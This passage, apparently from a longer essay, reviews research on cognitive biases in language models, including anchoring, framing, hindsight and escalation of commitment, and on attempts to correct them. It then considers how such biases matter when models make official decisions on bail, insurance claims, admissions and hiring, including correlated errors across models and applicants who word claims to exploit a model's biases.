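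Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that more capable models could be anchored more consistently. They took 62 forecasting questions from the experiment in *Fooling with facts*, such as what Tesla's share price would be next Tuesday, and added a low or a high hint. On the 54 questions that also came with relevant background, they compared each of three models' answers under the two hints. The higher hint failed to produce the higher answer in 11 of 162 comparisons, nine of them with GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

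A model can show anchoring consistently but only weakly. On one question, the two hints differed by 28. The average answers they produced differed by 22.5 for GPT-3.5, 7.3 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's answers varied so widely that noise sometimes hid the effect of the hints. Most hints were informative, such as last Tuesday's lowest and highest share prices, so a good forecaster would have given them some weight.

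### When reasoning has something to work with

These results make more sense if reasoning helps mainly when it can replace the misleading cue with something better. Lieder and colleagues' account of anchoring also suggests this, because further adjustment can correct an estimate only if the evidence supports a particular figure.

Kraishan's anchoring questions give a model no target figure. In one, a marketing manager must choose a budget after reading the number 87, and even long reasoning offers no way to calculate the right answer. A buyer in Takenami and colleagues' market has a target price to argue for, and if it expects a high opening offer, it can adjust downward. On base-rate problems, the model can calculate the exact answer.

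Jhang's results for gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. The model made almost no errors on problems with a calculable answer, whether the question described success rates or failure rates. But when the question only stated that something had happened and asked how likely it was, changing the answer format moved the model's estimates by more than ten percentage points.

Differences in method probably also matter. Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest reasoning effort, whereas GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens in Kraishan's test. QwQ and Qwen2.5 differ in training as well as in how long they reason. Nobody has yet varied reasoning length over a wide range while comparing questions that have a calculable answer with questions that don't.

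### Telling the model to ignore the cue

The simplest correction is to tell the model to ignore anything misleading. Lou and Sun tried this on 12 questions where the hints were forecasts by other people. Without the instruction, GPT-4o's answers after seeing the low and high forecasts differed by an average of 78 per cent of the gap between those forecasts. With it, they differed by 88 per cent. The figures for GPT-4 were 88 per cent without the instruction and 89 per cent with it. The instruction may have failed partly because it described the hint as an expert's answer.

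Jhang found that models can overcorrect for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. The experiment described an everyday situation and asked how likely a certain outcome was. Another version revealed the outcome, then asked the model to set that knowledge aside and judge from the situation alone. People who try this usually still show hindsight bias, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash rated outcomes as less likely when told they had happened. For Flash, the difference was about 4 percentage points, or 2 points at a lower reasoning setting.

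When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside but still asked for a judgement based on the situation alone, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points and Flash's by 0.9. The instruction therefore lowered both models' estimates, but most of Flash's shortfall remained without it.

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found that such instructions reduce some biases and worsen others. They greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option, raising a measure of independence from position by 40.5 per cent. A model gets a perfect score on this measure if it picks the first option half the time, but chance would give 37 per cent, so even a perfect score could leave some bias. On judgement biases such as anchoring, the instructions made the models agree with their own unbiased answers 4.4 per cent less often.

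One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can disregard the order of a list by comparing the options on their merits, but to disregard an anchor it has to determine what its answer would have been without one. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor, whose work Jhang cites, distinguish telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. Removing the anchor would work, but somebody must first recognise it as irrelevant.

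### Restating the number or adding an opposite one

Kraishan added one line telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering, the opposite of ignoring the anchor. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions and in five of the seven models. With so few questions, the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). The average reduction was 0.015, compared with an average anchoring score of 0.163, so even if the effect is real, it removes only about a tenth of the bias. Kraishan describes the instruction as redirecting attention, but the experiment doesn't show why anchoring fell, and repeating a number could just as easily have increased it.

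Lou and Sun had more success against anchoring when they gave GPT-4 the low and high forecasts together. When asked about the temperature in Ottawa, its average answer was 68°F without a forecast, 75.7 after a high one, 60.9 after a low one and 68.5 after both. With both forecasts, its answers were close to those it gave without a forecast on eight of the 12 questions. On the other four, both forecasts were higher than the answer it gave without one, and its answers rose, in one case from 16 to 22.

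Adding an opposite anchor therefore offsets the first anchor's effect without making the model less susceptible to anchoring. The forecasts in the Ottawa question were 60 and 76, and their midpoint, 68, is the unanchored answer, so GPT-4 may have just averaged them. Anyone who uses this method has to know roughly what the right answer is to put the anchors on either side of it.

### Asking for several estimates

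People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several and averaging them, because their random errors partly cancel out. The average squared error of k independent estimates with the same bias and standard deviation is

bias² + (standard deviation)² / k

The human insurance assessors have a bias of £1,000 and a standard deviation of £2,000. Averaging five of their independent valuations would cut the average squared error from 5 million to 1.8 million but leave the bias unchanged. Estimates that a language model lists in a single answer are not even independent, because it writes each one after seeing the earlier ones.

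Jhang tested whether the method nonetheless reduces bias in language models. The models gave either one answer or five estimates with weights adding up to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when asked for one figure. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and their weighted average was 1.9 per cent.

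The main study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions, and the preference for the status quo or a default option. Before collecting the main data, Jhang specified 45 statistical tests and the smallest effect that would count as important. Eleven tests showed a reliable effect, though not all of them concerned asking for five estimates. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, the correct probability was 100 per cent, but asking for five estimates increased the model's error by 10.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that no estimate can exceed 100, so any spread among the five pulls their average below 100. But on the same task, asking for five estimates reduced Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

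Results for the other biases were just as mixed:

- **Anchoring:** five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.
- **Hindsight:** Flash's average error went from −4.0 points to 0.5 at its high reasoning setting, which is close to a full correction.
- **Base rates:** the error rose by about 1 point in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol.
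- **Conjunctions:** the format had no reliable effect. Asking about the conjunction and its parts in one question, instead of separately, lowered the conjunction relative to its less likely part by 2 to 3 points in three models.
- **Status quo and defaults:** Jhang found no reliable effect of the format, or of the labels themselves.

Jhang then looked for a better version of the method. In a pilot with only four problems per format, GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one answer, 19.3 when it gave five estimates, and 7.3 when it first committed to one answer and then listed five estimates in ascending order. This last format also had the lowest average error on framing problems in a larger exploratory experiment with five models, though not in every model. But in a preregistered experiment with four models, neither committing first nor listing the estimates in order made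 a reliable difference overall.

That exploratory experiment also tested a three-line format in which the model stated a starting figure, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. The format reduced the average framing error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 from 14.9 to 10.2 points but raised GPT-4o mini's from 13.7 to 28.5, so a correction that helps one model can greatly increase the error of another.

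Changing the answer scale made the models copy numbers from the question less often, but it also made their answers less accurate. When the models answered probability problems on a scale from 0 to 100, 31 per cent of their responses repeated a percentage from the question. On scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, only 1 or 2 per cent did, but the average error rose by about 7 percentage points. An auditor who only counted copied numbers would have wrongly concluded that the models' judgement had improved.

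The clearest results come from a preregistered comparison of four ways to ask. The four models did not reason before answering unless the prompt required it. In a typical framing problem, 60 per cent of people belong to a group with a 50 per cent success rate and the rest to one with a 40 per cent success rate. The overall rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 per cent, and it is the same if the question gives failure rates of 50 and 60 per cent instead. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

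| Way of asking | Probability problems | Framing problems | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic written out | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Writing out the arithmetic removed the framing effect and nearly all the errors on the probability problems. Asking for several weighted estimates also reduced the framing effect, mostly in one model, Google's Gemma 4, but made the probability answers worse.

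Asking the models for weights increased the error on both kinds of problem. When Jhang recalculated the weighted responses as plain averages, the errors changed by less than 0.1 of a point. So the request increased the error by changing which estimates the models produced.

In a final experiment, the models gave probabilities for three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. The average error was 8.7 points when the models had to make their figures add up to 100, and 7.4 points when they answered freely and the figures were then rescaled to that total. Rescaling did not reliably help them pick the most likely outcome, and asking about each outcome separately brought no further reliable gain.

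### Changing the model from the inside

All these corrections change what the model reads or how it answers. Huang and colleagues also tried to change what happens inside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave two models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference:

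v = (average activations with encouragement) − (average activations with discouragement)

While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h − αv

Activation steering reduced the researchers' measure of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. For each model, they tried 31 values of α, the strength of the correction, at each of three layers. The best result from 93 settings is usually an overestimate unless it also holds on new questions.

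Steering probably didn't work by removing a specific bias. Pushing the model's activations in a calculated direction worked only 1.6 per cent better than pushing them in a random one, and a direction calculated for one family of biases worked about as well on another. Perhaps any disturbance disrupts the model's usual answers, including the biased ones. The measure counts only biased answers, so it wouldn't show whether other answers had moved too far the other way.

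Correcting biases lowered Llama 3.3's scores on 25 tests of general ability by less than 1 percentage point. Qwen2.5's scores fell by 19 points when the researchers corrected judgement biases, but by only about 1 point when they corrected its preference for the first option.

### What this means for self-repair

Omohundro expected that a mind able to inspect and change itself would remove its harmful errors. None of the models in these experiments could rewrite itself, so the results don't refute him, but they do show what such a mind would have to get right when correcting itself.

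An AI would have to notice a bias before it could correct it. In 32 of the 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction when the seller opened high, although they generally paid more. One buyer negotiating for an apartment paid $2,450 instead of $2,150 but rated the process and the relationship higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that bringing the seller down from a high price felt like a success, as it does to people. An AI that checked for mistakes by reviewing its own satisfaction would have missed this one. When Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to review and correct their reasoning, the forecasts the models had been shown still influenced them about as much as before.

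Access to its own activations would help a machine only if it interpreted them correctly. Huang and colleagues first trained a simple program to recognise bias from a model's activations, and it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They then discovered that it was detecting an extra instruction in the unbiased prompts. Their improved version still learned to distinguish prompts that encourage a shortcut from prompts that discourage it, which is not the same as predicting a biased answer.

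To correct its error, the machine would also need an accurate estimate of the error's direction and size. If Kraishan's framing result is right, a model that corrected for the human bias, using a score of 0.3, would move its own score from about −0.34 to −0.64, further from zero. It could have learned to make this correction from the psychology textbooks in its training data.

Correction looks most promising where the AI can calculate the right answer. Writing out the arithmetic eliminated the framing effect in Jhang's comparison, and an AI could do this routinely without understanding why it had made the error. Where no calculation is possible, it could run the paired tests researchers now use on copies of itself, and keep only the changes that made its answers shift less without damaging its other abilities. This would be far more reliable than introspection. But the tests only measure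 sensitivity to a cue, so the AI would still have to decide which cues should affect its answers. If it learned to ignore every number it had not calculated itself, it would no longer anchor on a random number from a roulette wheel, but it would also be unable to learn from other people's forecasts.

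## What changes when the biased reasoner holds an office

An official answers the same sort of question thousands of times, and many of the people who ask want a particular answer. This makes some errors matter less than a single test suggests and others much more. The case for giving such work to machines began with simple formulas, before language models existed.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions, such as a clinician's view of how a patient would fare, with those of statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well, and most later studies found the same. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's later summary that experts' informal judgement was more accurate in at most 5 per cent of 136 studies. Some of the remaining studies may have been ties rather than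 wins for the formula.

Studies in medicine often find no clear difference between doctors and prediction models. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared the two. The models had a median 0.73 chance of ranking a patient who later had the outcome as higher risk than one who did not. The doctors' median was 0.71, and guessing would score 0.5. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 found no significant difference. The models were better calibrated. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent go on to have the outcome. But only four studies compared calibration, and the reviewers thought that 39 of the 41 studies had serious weaknesses in their methods.

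The best-known evidence about officials comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant awaiting trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Comparing an algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got round this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges therefore release some defendants of the kind that strict judges jail, and how those defendants behave helps to show what the jailed ones would have done. In a simulation, the algorithm either reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

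Later research supports the view that many judges predict badly. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for being lenient. The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to override it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and, in a survey, gave more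 weight to things it could not see, such as a defendant's mental health and money troubles. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Putting a person in charge of a machine therefore made decisions worse on average in that city, although the best judges improved them. Even with a perfect prediction, someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies setting money bail, and that is a policy decision. The economist Alex Albright points out in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* that a recommendation goes further than a prediction because it ties a level of risk to an action.

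### What a fixed rule removes

A formula can beat an expert without being less biased. Mean squared error = bias² + noise², and a fixed rule has no noise because it always gives the same answer for the same file. The human insurance assessors have a bias of £1,000 and noise of £2,000, so any fixed rule with a bias below √(1,000² + 2,000²), or about £2,236, would do better, even one twice as biased as they are. The rule loses some of this advantage if it leaves out facts that the assessors use, because the resulting errors differ from claim to claim and add to the squared error as noise does.

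Court decisions have a lot of noise to remove. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, write that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's treatment varies from day to day. Angelova and colleagues found one reason for this variation. After someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges were much more likely to jail other defendants who looked low-risk, which did not detectably improve their record.

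Angelova and colleagues also built an algorithm that imitated the judges by predicting their release decisions from the court's records. The weaker judges did worse than this algorithm. It reproduced their general habits, including any bad ones, but not their departures from those habits in particular cases, and those departures made their decisions worse.

A language model isn't necessarily as consistent as Meehl's formulas or the bail algorithm. It can give different answers to the same file, and even at temperature zero it may respond differently to two files that state the same facts in different words. The formulas and the bail algorithm also learned from recorded outcomes, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people have written. Their success is good evidence that consistency helps, but it doesn't show how biased a language model would be in the same job.

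### A million claims

Squared error measures how wrong a typical decision is. An organisation that bears the consequences of all the decisions also has to consider whether the errors cancel out.

Suppose that 1,000 officials decide 1,000 insurance claims each. Every official has a personal error, which is the same on all of that official's claims. Some officials overpay and others underpay, so that the errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars. The net error in the total payout then has a standard deviation of

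1,000 × √1,000 × $500 ≈ $16 million

If one model replaces them all and overvalues every claim by $500, the total is wrong by 1,000,000 × $500, or $500 million. That is about 32 times their combined error, although the average squared error per claim is the same.

The claimants might still prefer the model, because it would pay two people with identical claims the same amount. If the officials' errors follow a bell curve, two such people with different officials will receive payments about 560 dollars apart on average.

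The example favours the officials by assuming that their errors average zero. Cognitive biases push most people in the same direction, so a bias that officials share does not cancel out. If all 1,000 officials overpaid by 500 dollars on top of their personal differences, the total would be wrong by $500 million, give or take $16 million, and the model would be no worse. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which people predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes. Participants who never learned whether they were right consistently overestimated the risk of violent crime. Bail judges are in much the same position, because they often never learn the outcome. Whether the model does worse than the officials therefore depends on whether its bias is larger than the one they share. If theirs is 100 dollars, the model's total error is five times as large.

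A model is also easier to correct. Suppose its errors average 500 dollars, with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars across claims. An auditor who establishes the right value of 400 random claims can estimate that average to within about 100 dollars, and a single change to the program then affects every later claim. Measuring the average error of each of 1,000 officials as precisely would take 400,000 audited claims, and the officials would then have to change their habits.

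In a 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that even if risk formulas are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, and therefore easier to improve and to bring under democratic control. His argument applies to formulas that anyone can read. A language model contains no such formula, so an auditor has to infer its errors from its decisions.

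A mistaken correction also affects every claim. If the model overpays a tenth of claims by 5,000 dollars and values the rest correctly, the average error is again 500 dollars. An auditor who subtracts 500 dollars from every claim will fix the total but underpay the 900,000 people whose claims were valued correctly.

### Whether several models restore independence

An office could try to make some errors cancel out again by using several models from different companies, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public rankings of models that record answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three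 wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong, and Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Still, if a buyer chooses the best model from each company, those models may be less independent than the buyer expects.

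Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves and counted any difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. This figure is probably too high, because a mistake in the human rating adds the same amount to both models' measured errors.

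Even a somewhat lower correlation would limit what an office can gain. If k models have errors with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each model's error has a standard deviation of 500 dollars, averaging five models with independent errors reduces it to 224 dollars. If the errors have a correlation of 0.65, averaging five models reduces it only to 424 dollars, and adding more models can't bring it below 403 dollars.

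A model that checks another model's decisions can miss errors that both make. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it often shared their mistakes. An applicant who appeals one model's decision to another may therefore get the same error again.

In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. Not all of these exclusions are mistakes, because some applicants suit none of the jobs.

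Variety also has drawbacks. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models agreed more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Kim and colleagues did not measure how closely human recruiters' errors agree, so the study doesn't show that replacing recruiters with models would reduce independence.

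### Admissions and moral advice

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, had language models play a college admissions officer. The prompt described a student and mentioned that the college typically admits 30 per cent. GPT-4 admitted 37.5 per cent of students when asked "Would you admit this student?" and 78 per cent when asked "Would you reject this student?"

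A tendency to answer "no" would explain this, since "no" rejects the student in the first version and admits the student in the second. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, admitting 68.5 per cent when asked about admitting and 52 per cent when asked about rejecting, as if it tended to answer "yes". A real college would presumably ask the same question about every applicant, so the wording would not make it treat similar students differently. But whoever drafted the question could double the number of places offered without noticing.

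The same researchers tested whether earlier decisions affect later ones. They showed the models the same students in different orders, with the previous decisions still in view. They then compared each student's admission rate across the orders with the overall rate. If a model admits 30 per cent of students and always makes the same decision about each, the average gap between the two rates is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If its decisions don't depend on the student, the gap is zero. GPT-4's average gap was 0.25. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that earlier decisions influenced later ones, but they didn't test the models without earlier decisions in view, so ordinary randomness could also explain the inconsistency. They didn't test human admissions officers, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

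Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction even when acting would do more good.

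The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes a second experiment, with 490 people, that confirmed the omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while the people did not. Someone who asks "Should I report my colleague?" and someone who asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" could therefore get opposite advice about the same situation. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas, but people did not.

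The preference for "no" is an error, because the phrasing doesn't change the situation. The preference for inaction is more debatable, since many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In an office, though, what counts as inaction depends on the rules. An administrator that strongly prefers inaction would tend to cut people off if a benefit stops unless somebody renews it, but keep paying identical claimants if the benefit continues until somebody stops it.

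Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that language models showed human-like biases when making clinical recommendations. In many cases these biases were larger than those of practising doctors. This is more worrying than a similar finding against the general public would be, because such a model would advise or replace doctors.

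### Persisting with a failing plan

Many officials run projects as well as decide cases, so they also have to know when to stop a project. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's investment experiment for o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. Playing a finance executive, the model put 10 million dollars into one of two divisions. It was then shown how both had done over five years and split another 20 million between them.

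When a division o4-mini had chosen did badly, the model gave it 4.65 million on average. When a predecessor had chosen the failing division, o4-mini gave it 5.18 million. This difference is small and the opposite of what Staw found, which was that students gave more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Barkett and colleagues tested no new human participants and compared their results with Staw's only in general terms.

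In a second experiment, o4-mini advised an executive. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 per cent of those trials. When a division was recovering, it supported moving money away in 85.8 per cent of trials. An adviser that is readier to abandon a recovering division than a failing one isn't weighing costs and benefits well, although Barkett and colleagues interpret these results as rational weighing.

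The third experiment had two copies of the model discuss the decision for three rounds. They escalated their commitment in 99.2 per cent of trials when they were equals, and in 46.2 per cent when one had the final say and the other only advised. If this is right, adding a second AI as a colleague could make the bias much worse. But the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money going to one of the divisions as 0.46 for one group, 0.99 for the other and 0.49 for both combined, but the combined average for two groups of almost equal size should be about 0.73. Somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

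In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for his job, was getting divorced and had to pay for a child's college education. The model gave that division 69 per cent of a 50-million-dollar budget on average, and at least 60 per cent in nearly every trial. The experiment had no version without this life story and no human comparison, so we can't tell which detail mattered. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division, so the model may have been accurately playing a man with a conflict of interest.

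The role an office assigns to a model needs care, because a model that divides money sensibly as an anonymous executive may not do so as a loyal champion of one department. None of these experiments tested an AI that had run a project for months. Such an AI would probably reread its own notes before each decision, and if it had repeatedly defended the original plan in them, they might affect it much as the vice-president's history did.

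### Applicants who know the bias

In all these experiments the researcher chose the misleading detail. In an office, the applicant can choose it, and will pick whichever one pays.

Suppose an insurer's program raises its valuation by 20 cents for every extra dollar the claimant asks for. Someone with a $6,000 claim who asks for $18,000 instead of $8,000 will receive $2,000 more. If 100,000 claimants learn to do this, it will cost the insurer $200 million. The trick is realistic, since the hints that Lou and Sun planted and the high opening offers in Takenami and colleagues' market had similar effects. However, a good assessor would also give the amount claimed some weight.

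People also try to sway human officials with high demands, but officials differ, and an applicant seldom knows which one will read the file. An official who sees a hundred inflated claims in a week may also become suspicious, while a model that processes each claim separately will not detect the pattern. If the model is sold to the public, an adviser can privately search for the most effective wording and sell it to clients. The same wording may then work at every office that uses the model.

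Applying to more firms, by contrast, helps less when they all use the same model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, somebody who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about seven times as likely to find work if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. When the same model keeps rejecting an application, the applicant has more reason to look for wording that the model favours.

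An applicant might exploit the preference for "no" by ending a letter with "Is there any reason to refuse this application?" Echterhoff and colleagues changed the college's question, not the student's letter, so an office would have to test whether this works. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) combines nine biases in the model's task with biases in what the user writes, using about 150 scenarios for each combination. An office could apply this design to its own applicants' arguments and repeat the test as those arguments change.

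Human-like biases and unfamiliar ones would benefit different applicants. If a model anchors on the first number it sees, as people do, anyone who has haggled over a car knows to start with a high one. If it instead responds to some odd feature of a file that no person would think of, only applicants with the resources to search for that feature will benefit. When the office has a fixed budget, their gains leave less for everyone else.

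The office can remove some of these opportunities, for instance by hiding the amount claimed until the model has valued the loss. It could also keep its methods secret, but then the public couldn't check them, and Shalizi's reason for preferring formulas would no longer apply. Publishing a rule is fairly safe if the rule depends on facts that applicants can't easily change or fake, such as a verified repair bill, but much riskier if the decision can depend on how somebody words a letter.
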